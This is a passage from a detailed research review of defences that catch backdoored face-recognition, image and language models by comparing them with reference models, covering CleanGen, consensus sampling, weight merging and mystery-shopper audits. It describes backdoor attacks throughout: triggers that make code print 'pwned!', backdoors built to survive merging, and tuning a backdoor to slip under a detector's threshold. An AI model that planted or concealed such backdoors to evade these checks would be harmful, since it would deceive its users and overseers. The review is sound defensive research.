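
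Whether a false-alarm rate of one in 20 is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An airport could send those passengers to an officer who compares the face with the passport. But officers who see 500 false alarms for each real one may stop looking carefully. If a phone refused its owner that often, the owner would probably turn the check off.

### Similar models give a clearer signal

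The clean FaceNet was much better than InsightFace at exposing a backdoored FaceNet. At the 1% threshold with the large trigger, the check missed 0.56% or 1.54% of attacks with the clean FaceNet and 36.63% or 49.30% with InsightFace, depending on which model was the reference.

A likely reason is that two FaceNets trained on the same dataset agree closely on clean photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of clean photographs have a similarity above 0.8 in a pair of FaceNets, but only above 0.4 in a pair that includes InsightFace. The first pair would then flag a triggered photograph with a similarity of 0.6, but the second would not. Ordinary differences between models can therefore hide the difference that a backdoor makes.

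This puts the defender in a difficult position, because the FaceNets' shared training dataset also makes them more likely to have matching backdoors. Let $c$ be the chance that the second model has a backdoor matching the first model's, and let $m$ be the share of attacks that the check misses otherwise. If matching backdoors never cause an alarm, the overall chance of missing an attack is

$$c + (1 - c)\,m$$

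Now suppose that InsightFace has no chance of sharing the backdoor. The clean FaceNet's advantage disappears once the chance that a second FaceNet shares the backdoor reaches a certain level. Using the results above, averaged over the two choices of reference model, these break-even levels are:

| Threshold | Large trigger | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77% | 63% |
| 1% | 42% | 23% |
| 5% | 7% | 1.5% |

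At the 1% threshold with the large trigger, another FaceNet is better unless the chance of a shared backdoor exceeds 42%. At the 5% threshold, InsightFace is better if that chance exceeds 7%, or 1.5% with the small trigger. A more independent model is therefore better for a defender who can tolerate many false alarms, while a defender who needs few false alarms gains a lot from a similar model.

The choice of second model also depends on the likely source of the attack. If the defender mainly fears that someone poisoned CASIA-WebFace, another model trained on it could easily have the same backdoor, so InsightFace is the obvious choice. If the defender mainly fears that someone tampered with one downloaded file, a FaceNet that another party trained on the same data may be safer than the shared data suggests.

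The experiment doesn't show which kind of difference weakens the signal, because InsightFace differs from FaceNet in both architecture and training data. Pairing two FaceNets trained on different datasets might keep most of the sensitivity with much less risk of a shared backdoor, but Unnervik and colleagues didn't test such a pair. McNeely-White and colleagues found that conversions between models trained on different datasets often worked well, which gives some reason for optimism, but they measured average recognition rather than how well a pair detects backdoors.

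The choice of reference model can also matter. At the 5% threshold with the large trigger, the check missed 12.78% of attacks with InsightFace as the reference model but only 1.93% when the roles were reversed. Unnervik and colleagues suggest converting in both directions and combining the two similarities, which would require a second conversion layer but no third model.

### Why two backdoored FaceNets did worse with the large trigger

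When both FaceNets have backdoors but the photograph carries only one model's trigger, the other model should behave like a clean FaceNet. The results for the small trigger fit this prediction. At the 1% threshold, two backdoored FaceNets missed 12.24% of attacks, while pairs with the clean FaceNet missed 11.10% or 13.21%.

With the large trigger, pairs of two backdoored FaceNets unexpectedly missed 31.17% of attacks, at least 20 times the rate for pairs that included the clean FaceNet. Chapter 5 of Unnervik's thesis doesn't explain this result specifically, but it makes the general points that the worse model limits a pair's performance and that some of the backdoors were imperfect. Imperfect backdoors can't be the whole explanation, because the large-trigger FaceNets were easy to detect when paired with the clean one.

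One possible explanation (an inference) is that the backdoors slightly changed how each network handles a few clean photographs. Two backdoored networks would then disagree strongly on more clean photographs than a backdoored network and a clean one would. This would lower the 1% threshold and let more attacks pass. It would also explain why the gap almost disappears at the 5% threshold, which depends less on the few photographs with the strongest disagreement.

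Both networks may also have learned to respond to the checkerboard itself, in which case the second might react somewhat to a checkerboard on the wrong person's face. This too is an inference. The reaction would cause a miss only if it brought the two embeddings closer together, and it isn't obvious why it would.

Neither idea explains why the small trigger had no such effect. The tables also combine the results for many pairs, so a few unusual pairs could account for much of the difference. Comparing the thresholds and similarities of individual pairs would be a good way to check this.

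### Backdoors that work only partly

Unnervik and colleagues attribute many of the misses to backdoors that don't move the embedding all the way to the victim's. In their example, the photograph of Bruce Lee with the checkerboard is 0.87 from an ordinary photograph of him and 1.11 from a genuine photograph of Atkinson, so the backdoor has moved Lee's embedding away from its usual position but not all the way to Atkinson's.

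They also plotted the embeddings of two backdoored FaceNets. In the one with the more effective backdoor, the trigger moved the impersonator's photographs towards the victim's, as intended. The impersonator's photographs without the trigger had also shifted, which makes false alarms more likely for that person. In the other network, the victim's photographs no longer formed a cluster, and the trigger moved the impersonator's photographs further from them.

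Unnervik and colleagues expect a better backdoor to be easier to detect because it would make the two models disagree more. To simulate an ideal backdoor, which would produce the victim's exact embedding, they gave the two models photographs of different people. The similarities were fairly well separated from those for clean photographs in every pair of models they plotted.

The results for real backdoors only partly support this. The large trigger was more reliable to train, and pairs with the clean FaceNet detected it more often than the small trigger at the 1% threshold, but pairs with InsightFace detected it slightly less often. The two triggers also differ in other ways, and there were only six small-trigger networks, so this comparison is inconclusive.

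An attacker who knows about the check could also weaken the backdoor to avoid detection. In the Bruce Lee example, the system accepts Lee as Atkinson at any distance below 0.25. If these are cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity), the normal distance of 1.32 between Lee and Atkinson corresponds to an angle of about 109 degrees, and the acceptance threshold to about 41 degrees. The backdoor therefore needs to move Lee only about 67 degrees. If the second model places Lee correctly and the conversion is perfect, the similarity is then about 0.39, compared with −0.32 for a backdoor that moves Lee all the way to Atkinson. A pair with a threshold below 0.39 would miss the attack.

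The defender can respond by accepting people only at shorter distances, which forces the attacker to move Lee further but turns away more genuine users. The defender can also choose a more similar second model, which allows a higher threshold but raises the risk of matching backdoors. Unnervik and colleagues trained their backdoors without trying to evade the check, so their results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who did.

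### Combinations that nobody tested

The paper's abstract reports that the method works when the two models have different architectures and training datasets, and when both are backdoored. The experiments support each claim, but with different pairs of models. Only FaceNets had backdoors, so every pair with two backdoored models shared an architecture and a training dataset. No experiment paired a backdoored FaceNet with a backdoored InsightFace, although most defenders would probably use two models from separate suppliers.

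If the backdoor in InsightFace stays inactive, such a pair should detect attacks about as well as a backdoored FaceNet paired with the clean InsightFace, which missed 32% to 49% of attacks at the 1% threshold and 2% to 13% at the 5% threshold. This is a rough guess from the existing results, and the surprising result with two large-trigger FaceNets is a reason not to rely on it.

Unnervik and colleagues didn't test matching backdoors either. They could have done so by poisoning the training data of two FaceNets with the same trigger, impersonator and victim. Perfect backdoors would evade the check every time, but imperfect ones might raise some alarms if the two networks moved Lee by different amounts or in different directions. An experiment could measure how often this happens, and would be especially useful for pairs with different architectures, which might learn the same poisoned photographs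 somewhat differently.

The experiments also did not test pairs of backdoors with the same trigger but different targets, or photographs that contain both models' triggers. In either case, both backdoors would be active at once. The models should disagree if the targets are far apart, but nobody has checked whether the conversion makes this disagreement large enough to detect.

### Related methods since 2024

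Nobody seems to have published a replication of the pairing experiments, but *From Detection to Correction* (2025) presents a related defence for face recognition, called TrueBiometric. It uses a majority vote among several vision-language models to detect triggers in photographs, then adds noise to neutralise the triggers. Because these models detect triggers directly, the defender doesn't have to convert embeddings.

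*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes RTTD, a method in which a customer sends the same training job to several cloud providers and compares the results. RTTD normally relies on the providers not colluding, but in one test a malicious provider returned five identical backdoored models and RTTD still detected it. This suggests that comparison can work when the backdoors match, but an attacker who trained the models separately could give them the same backdoor without making them identical. A customer with only two models would also have far less to compare.

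The closest relative of model pairing is a method for offline inspection by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*. A customer gives two providers the same clean dataset, architecture and settings, and each provider returns a model. The customer assumes neither model to be clean and proceeds in two stages:

1. Search for a mask and a pattern that, when added to ordinary images, make the models' internal features differ as much as possible and push the output towards one target. This identifies a possible trigger.
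2. Train each model a little further on 10% of the clean data. If the possible trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, flag that model as backdoored.

The first stage uses centred kernel alignment to measure the difference between the models, comparing how each one groups the same set of inputs. Rotating or uniformly rescaling one model's features doesn't change the result, so the method needs no conversion layer. The second stage is meant to tell a real backdoor from an ordinary weakness. It examines each model separately, so it can show which one has the backdoor.

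For each type of attack on image classifiers, Wang and colleagues used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. The method detected 97.5% to 100% of the backdoors and flagged at most 5% of the clean models. With LLaVA, a vision-language model, it detected 90% to 95% and flagged up to 10% of the clean ones. Removing the second stage left the detection rate unchanged in their tests but raised the false-positive rate to between 10% and 30%.

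Wang and colleagues mention that both models could be backdoored but don't report results for that case separately. The first stage's search for differences should still work if the backdoors differ. If the backdoors match, the models might not differ much on triggered inputs, so the search would have to rely mainly on the push towards a single target. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the detection works. The method needs access to the models' internal features, so unlike model pairing, it can't check a model that a supplier offers only as an online service.

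## Experiments with language models: comparing word probabilities and averaging weights

Two language models can give equally good answers in different words, so a defender can't flag every difference between them. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares how likely each model was to write the same words. The method works at run time, and the researchers also tested it with reference models that had backdoors of their own.

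### How CleanGen works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model gives the attacker's preferred tokens much higher probabilities than a model without that backdoor does.

CleanGen uses a main model, which writes the answer and may be backdoored, and a reference model, which can be less capable. It works as follows:

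1. The main model proposes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads the same text and calculates the probability that it would have given each of those tokens.
3. For each token, a program divides the main model's probability by the reference model's.
4. If all four ratios are below 20, the tokens stay. Otherwise, the program discards the first token whose ratio is 20 or more, along with everything after it, and inserts the reference model's own choice in its place.
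5. The main model continues from there.

Suppose the attacker wants the main model to add a line to its Python code that prints "pwned!". The main model gives the first token of that line a probability of 0.9, and the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 90, so the program replaces the token. But if the reference model has the matching backdoor, it might give the token a probability of 0.8. The ratio would then be about 1.1, so the program would keep the malicious line.

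Each probability depends on the text so far, so CleanGen has to detect the attack early. Once half of the word "pwned" has been generated, even a clean model will give the other half a high probability, and the ratio will be close to 1. But replacing a single early token may be enough to steer the main model back to a normal answer.

CleanGen needs no conversion layer like the one for face-recognition models, but both models must split text into the same tokens, which in practice favours models from the same family. All the main and reference models that Li and colleagues used came from Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, so their results don't show how well CleanGen would work with two unrelated models.

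### Results with ordinary reference models

Li and colleagues built their reference models by training Llama models a little further on 2,000 examples from public datasets. They then tested CleanGen on five attacks from earlier research:

| Input that sets off the attack | What the attacker wants | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Joe Biden | Negative answers | 35% | 2% |
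| Requests for Python code | Code that prints "pwned!" | 45% | 0% |
| Ordinary questions | A mention of McDonald's | 20% | 0% |
| A banking question, then one about robbery | Help with the robbery | 65% | 2% |
| A banking question and a harmful request together | Help with the request | 77% | 3% |

The McDonald's attack is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because it has no special trigger. In one example, the model brought up the company's logo when asked only "What is a polygon?"

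CleanGen hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers, but they took about 30% longer to generate. The reference model can score four tokens in a single pass, which limits the delay. Checking more tokens at once would take fewer passes, but CleanGen would also discard more text after each replacement.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, describe an attack that model comparison stopped but two other defences barely weakened. The trigger is an emotional style, such as an angry or impatient tone, which a user can express in many ways. It makes the model reply, "Thank you for your question, but humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence." On Llama 2, the attack worked 99.55% of the time. Removing unusual words from the prompt left the rate at 99.45%, and further training on clean data left it at 94.10%. CleanGen with a clean reference model reduced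 the rate to zero for this attack and two others.

CleanGen checks the answer rather than the trigger, so a vague trigger doesn't help the attacker here. A clean model is unlikely to write that sentence in reply to a request for help with grammar. Liu and colleagues note that the defender needs access to the token probabilities and a trusted reference model suited to the same task. A service that returns only text does not provide the probabilities.

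Subtler attacks should be harder to catch. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't reach 20 if the reference model gives a token a probability above 5%. Suppose a clean coding model chooses an unsafe function 6% of the time, and a backdoored one always chooses it when the trigger is present. The ratio is about 17, so CleanGen doesn't flag the function. The five attacks in the table all predate CleanGen, so nobody designed them to stay below its threshold.

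Even so, CleanGen seems to do fairly well against some subtle attacks. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on backdoors that slant a model's opinions on a topic. CleanGen brought the answers closer to normal than CROW, a defence that doesn't use a second model, and the paper attributes CleanGen's success to its use of one.

### When the reference model also has a backdoor

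Li and colleagues considered it impractical to obtain a model that is provably clean. They require only that the same attacker hasn't compromised both models. To test this, they took three of the backdoors and used each backdoored model as the reference for the other two. The table shows how often the main model's attack succeeded:

| Main model's backdoor | No defence | Reference with code backdoor | Reference with McDonald's backdoor | Reference with banking backdoor |
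|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pwned!" in code | 45% | Left out | 0% | 5% |
| McDonald's | 20% | 0% | Left out | 4% |
| Banking and harmful request | 77% | 0% | 0% | Left out |

The backdoored reference models worked almost as well as the ordinary ones, as expected when the backdoors differ. A model that has learned to print "pwned!" still gives an unexpected mention of McDonald's a low probability, as a clean model would. The quality of ordinary answers fell by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point benchmark.

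Li and colleagues left out pairs with the same backdoor because their method assumes that such pairs don't occur, though they acknowledge that this assumption might be false. The ratio of 1.1 in the example above suggests that CleanGen would miss the attack. A test would still have been useful, because two models can learn the same poisoned examples to different degrees. If the main model gave a malicious token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gave it only 0.04, CleanGen would catch the attack.

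### When the input carries the reference model's trigger

The test also left out a more worrying case, in which the prompt contains the reference model's trigger. CleanGen compares the two models but also lets the reference model write part of the answer, and that part could then be malicious.

Suppose a clean main model receives a harmful request and gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.9. The reference model's backdoor is active and makes it likely to comply, so it gives the same token a probability of only 0.01. The ratio is again 90, so CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice, which is the start of the harmful answer. The main model then continues from that text, and if it starts to refuse again, CleanGen can make the same kind of replacement.

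This is an inference from the design, because Li and colleagues measured only how often the main model's attack succeeded and didn't report what happened when a prompt carried the reference model's trigger. Two of their six tests used a reference model with the McDonald's backdoor, which ordinary questions can set off, so they could have checked for the problem by counting mentions of McDonald's in the answers.

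The takeover would work only if the reference model gave the main model's token at most one-twentieth of the probability that the main model gives it. If the main model gave the refusal a probability of 0.9 and a weak backdoor in the reference model left it at 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the refusal would stay. But Li and colleagues designed CleanGen around the observation that active backdoors produce very lopsided probabilities, which should also hold for a backdoor in the reference model.

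The earlier invented numbers gave each model a 10.9% chance of having a backdoor, so without CleanGen there is a 10.9% chance that an attacker can exploit one in the main model. Now suppose that CleanGen blocks every backdoor in the main model that the reference model doesn't share, but always lets an active backdoor in the reference model take over. The attacker can then exploit any backdoor in the reference model, whether or not the main model shares it, so the risk is still 10.9%. The defender benefits only if the reference model is less likely to have a backdoor than the main model. That may well be true if the defender trains the reference model further on carefully chosen data, but its base model still came from somebody else.

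### Why an alarm would go off too often

One remedy is to treat a high ratio as an alarm and withhold the answer, instead of letting the reference model rewrite it. However, CleanGen can use a low threshold only because most of its mistakes are harmless, such as wrongly replacing "large" with "big".

On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. If it replaced exactly 5%, independently of each other, the chance of at least one replacement in an answer of 100 tokens would be

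$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%. Even at 1% of tokens, it would be 63%. A defender who held back every answer with a flagged token would hold back most of them.

*DualSentinel* (2026), which presents a different detector, reports this kind of problem with CleanGen. In its tests on Llama 2 13B, CleanGen flagged every answer under attack but also every clean one. The paper attributes these false alarms to the gap in ability between the two models. A strong model often assigns a high probability to an answer when a weaker one does not, which makes the ratio high even when the answer is clean. CleanGen also missed many attacks on Qwen models, for which the reference model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

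A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. Li and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50, and attack success never exceeded 4%, so there may be room to raise the threshold. They didn't report how many whole answers each threshold would flag.

Using a clean reference model can sometimes make detection worse. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words. Its detector can take some of its probabilities from either the clean base model or the suspect model itself. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, both versions caught 99% of triggered inputs for one attack. For another attack, the version with the clean base model caught 46%, while the version without it caught 99%.

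### Declining to answer instead of replacing words

Another way to use two models is to combine their word probabilities. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (2024) does this with an untrusted large model and a harmless small one. If the small model also has a backdoor, the combined model can produce malicious output from either.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that treats all the models alike and trusts none in particular. With two models, it works as follows:

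1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a complete answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have written exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of these two numbers divided by their average.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After $R$ failed attempts, give no answer.

If one model gives a malicious answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01, their average is 0.455, and the program accepts the answer about 2% of the time. This rate is the same whichever model has the backdoor, so a backdoored reference model can't control the output. If the models have matching backdoors and give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the program accepts it 94% of the time.

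Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times what it would be with the safer model alone. If the safer model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in a million, and the program makes up to 20 attempts ($R = 20$), the chance is at most one in 50,000. The proof doesn't require anyone to define "harmful" or to know which model is safer. To defeat the method with a backdoor, an attacker has to plant the same one in both models. With more than two models, the attacker has to plant it in more of them than the defender assumed could be unsafe.

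The drawback is that the program may hardly ever answer. For each possible answer, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and let $Z$ be the sum of these over all answers. This measures how much the models overlap. The chance of getting no answer is

$$(1 - Z)^R$$

If the overlap is 1% and the program makes 20 attempts, this is about 82%. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, because even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Their method is better suited to short answers with few possible wordings, such as "yes", "no" or a chemical formula.

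They tried the program on pictures from three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the program never returned a picture with a hidden number, and it always returned some picture when allowed up to four attempts. But the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Two separately trained models would have been a much harder test.

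An attacker with a backdoor in one of two models can also use the trigger to stop the program from answering. In a run-time check this is mostly a good outcome, since the attack fails and the missing answer alerts the defender. A defender who needs answers even during an attack must have a majority of safe models, and so at least three models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) continues this work and assumes that an attacker fully controls the unsafe models.

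### Averaging the weights of suspect models

CleanGen and consensus sampling both require the defender to keep running at least two models. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, instead merge several suspect models into one before use. They take the average of each weight across the models:

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_n\right)$$

This isn't a comparison, but it depends on the same assumption that the models don't share a backdoor.

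They tested the method on five copies of BERT, a small language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each copy had a backdoor with a different trigger, and the target was always "negative". The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | All five and the clean model merged | Clean model alone |
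|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| A type of sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words associated with negative reviews | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column shows how often a clean model calls these triggered reviews negative. This rate is above zero because the model makes ordinary mistakes, and some triggers also make a review sound more negative. The 48.6% in the bottom row is only about seven points worse than the clean model's rate. The merged models classified about 93% of ordinary reviews correctly, as the separate models had.

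Surprisingly, merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one backdoored model with a clean one, probably because each backdoored model then contributes one-fifth of the average instead of half.

A simplified example shows how the number of models averaged can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a model gives a positive review a score of +3 and classifies anything below zero as negative. In a backdoored model, the trigger subtracts 10, so the score falls to −7 and the attack succeeds. If we average this model with one that ignores the trigger, the trigger subtracts 5, so the score is −2 and the attack still succeeds. If we average it with four models that ignore the trigger, the trigger subtracts only 2, so the score is +1 and the attack fails.

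This approximation is reasonable for closely related models, though neural networks are more complicated. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes how averaging the weights of two models that start from the same pretrained model gives nearly the same internal features as averaging their features.

The example also shows when merging fails. If two of the five models have the same backdoor, the trigger subtracts 4 points, and the attack succeeds with a score of −1. If all five have the same backdoor, averaging preserves it in full. Different backdoors could also combine if they share a target, as those in this experiment did. A review containing two of the triggers would then lose 4 points as well. This last prediction comes only from the simplified example, because Arora and colleagues report attack success for one trigger at a time.

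### How many models it takes

Merging helps much less when a defender has only two models. When Arora and colleagues merged the backdoored model that responds to rare words with one clean model trained on different reviews, the attack still succeeded 78% to 99.5% of the time, depending on where the reviews came from. When they merged the backdoored model with three such clean models, the attack succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% when they merged the five backdoored models. For the other triggers, these two merges also gave results within about ten points of each other. The number of models therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they are clean.

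The results also depend on how long each model was trained. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean one trained for three gave an attack success rate of 67.3%, well above the rates for the other combinations. This is a problem for defenders because they usually don't know how long a downloaded model was trained. Merging all six models gave fairly steady results even when training times varied.

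The method also worked on larger models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It worked less well on a dataset of offensive posts, where the average attack success rate was 50.5% after merging, compared with 42.4% for a clean model.

Models can be averaged only if they have the same architecture and perform the same task. The defender couldn't average FaceNet with InsightFace, for example, because their weights don't correspond. In most research on merging, the models also start from the same pretrained model. Averaging can't remove a backdoor that was already in that pretrained model, since all the models started with it.

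If the merged model behaves well, the defender still doesn't know whether any of the original models had a backdoor, or which supplier to avoid in future. The defender might find out by running an original model alongside the merged one. If merging has removed a backdoor, the two should give different outputs when someone uses the trigger, and the defender would have good reason to suspect the original. Arora and colleagues did not try this.

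### Backdoors that survive merging

The attackers in these experiments didn't expect anyone to merge their models. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) used image classifiers to study attackers who do expect merging. They confirmed that merging defeats ordinary backdoors, reducing their success rates to below 20%. They then designed a backdoor that works whether the merged model gives the attacker's weights a large or a small share. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker supplied only one of the merged models. In the film-review example, a trigger that subtracted 20 points instead of 10 would have a similar advantage, because it would still subtract 4 after averaging over five models.

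Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, made backdoors that withstood merging with nine clean models. They explain that some triggers persist because they exploit weaknesses that the shared pretrained model already had. The clean models therefore also respond to these triggers to some extent, so merging with them dilutes the backdoor less.

Defenders can also use this similarity between backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues plant a simple backdoor in a model, measure how it changes the weights, and subtract that change from the merged model. They report that this weakens unknown backdoors too. Still, *From Parameters to Feature Space* notes that researchers have developed only a few defences specifically for merged models.

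Language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a malicious model that passes on its backdoor when a user merges it with others. They found that the attack also worked against CleanGen, a run-time check, so a defender can't assume that such a check will stop a backdoor that merging failed to remove.

Merging can even create a backdoor that none of the original models had. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, that uses several models that are harmless separately but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker must control all of them. The 2026 paper considers whether a single model that appears safe could have the same effect when a user merges it with models the attacker doesn't control.

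Comparing the original models with each other would not expose such an attack, because none of them responds to the trigger. The defender would have to examine the merged model, and could use one of the originals as the reference. On a triggered input, the original should behave normally while the merged model does not, so a run-time check on this pair should detect the attack. However, the defender would again have to run two models.

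## Experiments with a set of trusted reference models

Comparing a single pair of models shows how much they differ, but not how much two clean models would differ. An auditor who can train several clean models can measure that variation first. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested this approach on image classifiers.

### Ordering a model from the provider

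In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies a dataset and a training recipe, and the provider returns a trained model. Repeating the training wouldn't give identical weights, so the authority proceeds as follows:

1. Train 14 clean models on the same dataset with the same recipe, changing only the random numbers.
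2. Train 14 more models with backdoors that the authority plants itself.
3. Measure the distance between the ordered model and each clean model. The median of these distances is the ordered model's score.
4. Judge the ordered model to be backdoored if its score is above a threshold.

The poisoned models serve only to set the threshold. The authority doesn't know which backdoor the provider might use, so it plants others and relies on them having a similar effect.

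The trigger for each backdoor in this study is a whole kind of picture unrelated to the model's task, rather than a pattern added to a picture. For example, one model that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as horses and ships, learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. Berta and colleagues call these semantic backdoors. Many existing detectors miss them because they search for a small added pattern.

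### Measuring the distance

A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and answers with the class that scores highest. Berta and colleagues tried several distances and found that the most reliable one compares the logits directly. If two models give an image the lists of logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, their distance on that image is

$$d = 1 - \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

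Suppose the classes are horse, ship and frog, and a clean model gives a photograph of a horse the logits (5, 1, 0). A second model gives it (4, 1, 1) and a third gives it (4, 3, 0). All three models classify the photograph as a horse, but the second is at distance 0.03 from the clean model and the third is at distance 0.10. The method can therefore detect differences between models that predict the same class.

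The authority repeats this for many images and takes the standard deviation of the results, which worked better overall than the average. The standard deviation is large when two models are close on some images and far apart on others, which seems likely if the provider has tampered with only one class.

Berta and colleagues also compared several kinds of test input. The simplest were ordinary test images, training images and random noise. They also tried adversarial images, which a program alters so that the model misclassifies them, and "inverted" images, which a program generates from the suspect model. To make an inverted image, the program looks for internal features that make the model confident of a class but differ from those of a real picture of that class, then generates a picture with those features. For the model that classified fruit as horses, some of the inverted "horses" looked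 like fruit, so generating these images is in effect a search for the trigger.

To set the threshold and to report their results, Berta and colleagues used Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of backdoored models flagged} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1$$

Guessing gives a J of about 0 and perfect detection gives 1. Flagging 13 of 14 backdoored models and passing 13 of 14 clean ones gives 0.86. The authority chooses the threshold that gives the highest J on its own models.

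### How well it worked

Berta and colleagues treated each of their 28 models in turn as the ordered model and used the other 27 as the authority's set. The table gives J for ordinary test images from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, alongside results for K-Arm, a detector that searches a single model for a small trigger. In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial images. The fractions are the most each pixel could change, as a share of its full range.

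| Training | CIFAR-10, distance | CIFAR-10, K-Arm | Imagenette, distance | Imagenette, K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

K-Arm is at a disadvantage here because it uses no reference models and these backdoors have no small trigger. A fairer comparison is with ModelDiff, an earlier distance measure that Berta and colleagues used with the same reference set. It scored 0.79 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.29 to 0.79 on Imagenette, so the choice of distance measure matters as well as the reference models.

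With only 28 models, the figures are imprecise. A J of 0.86 means 26 of the 28 verdicts were correct, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.58. Berta and colleagues also chose their preferred distance using most of these models, which probably inflates the results a little.

They then tried other architectures on CIFAR-10, and other datasets with the original architecture, ResNet-18. All of these models had ordinary training:

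| Test inputs | WideResNet | ConvNeXt | ViT | Dog breeds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Training images | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Inverted images | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

The method worked well on all three architectures but much less well on faces. The face models identified 100 people, and the backdoor made them identify one outsider as one of the 100, without an added pattern such as a checkerboard. The highest J for these models, with the best choice of test inputs, was 0.71. Berta and colleagues point out that the authority can choose whichever dataset and inputs suit the method. An authority acting as a mystery shopper can do this, but someone who has to check a particular face-recognition system can't.

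Ordinary images can expose a backdoor even though none of them contains the trigger. A signature-type backdoor, like those in the proofs about offline testing, changes a model's outputs only on triggered inputs, but poisoning the training data is much less precise. Berta and colleagues found that poisoned models often assigned all sorts of images from outside the task to the poisoned class, not only the kind the attacker had chosen. The same training could easily shift the logits for ordinary images too.

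### A provider who knows the test

A provider who expects this test can try to remove the side effects. In the adaptive attack that Berta and colleagues designed, the provider first trains a clean model, then copies it and trains the copy on poisoned data with the loss

$$\alpha \times \text{classification error} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{distance from the clean model}$$

The second term applies only to clean images. A small $\alpha$ hides the backdoor better but also makes it harder to activate.

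The detection test used 25 clean models and 25 backdoored ones, including 15 from the adaptive attack. With a reference set of 180 models, ordinary test images gave a J of 0.48, or 37 correct verdicts out of 50, and inverted images gave 0.72, or 43 out of 50. A reference set of 28 models did only slightly worse, with 0.39 and 0.68. This fits the explanation above that the authority needs inputs resembling the trigger once the provider has made the model behave normally on ordinary images. But inverted images were almost useless on faces, and nobody has tested the adaptive attack on faces.

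The authority doesn't need to have anticipated the attack, since inverted images also worked well when its own poisoned models came from ordinary poisoning and the provider's came from the adaptive attack. But this was only one adaptive attack, designed by the same people who built the detector, and they say a better one may exist.

Berta and colleagues estimate that the method costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse its reference models for as long as the test task stays secret. The method also flags differences unrelated to backdoors. For example, a model may end up far from the clean ones because the provider cut training short to save money, which a customer would want to know too. A provider who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper can deliver a clean model, so passing the test is weak evidence about the models that other customers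 receive.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Language models are often fine-tuned versions of a public base model, meaning someone has trained the base further for a particular task. An auditor can fine-tune the same base on harmless data to get clean reference models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses such reference models to find part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model.

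In one test model, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Normally, the model correctly named a country's capital even if the user suggested a wrong one. With the trigger in front of the question, it agreed with the user. The model has to recognise the word "ledger" to respond to it in this way, so fine-tuning should have changed the early layers in ways that affect that word more than others.

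Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, a program calculates how strongly this difference, $\Delta W$, acts on the token's internal representation $x_k$:

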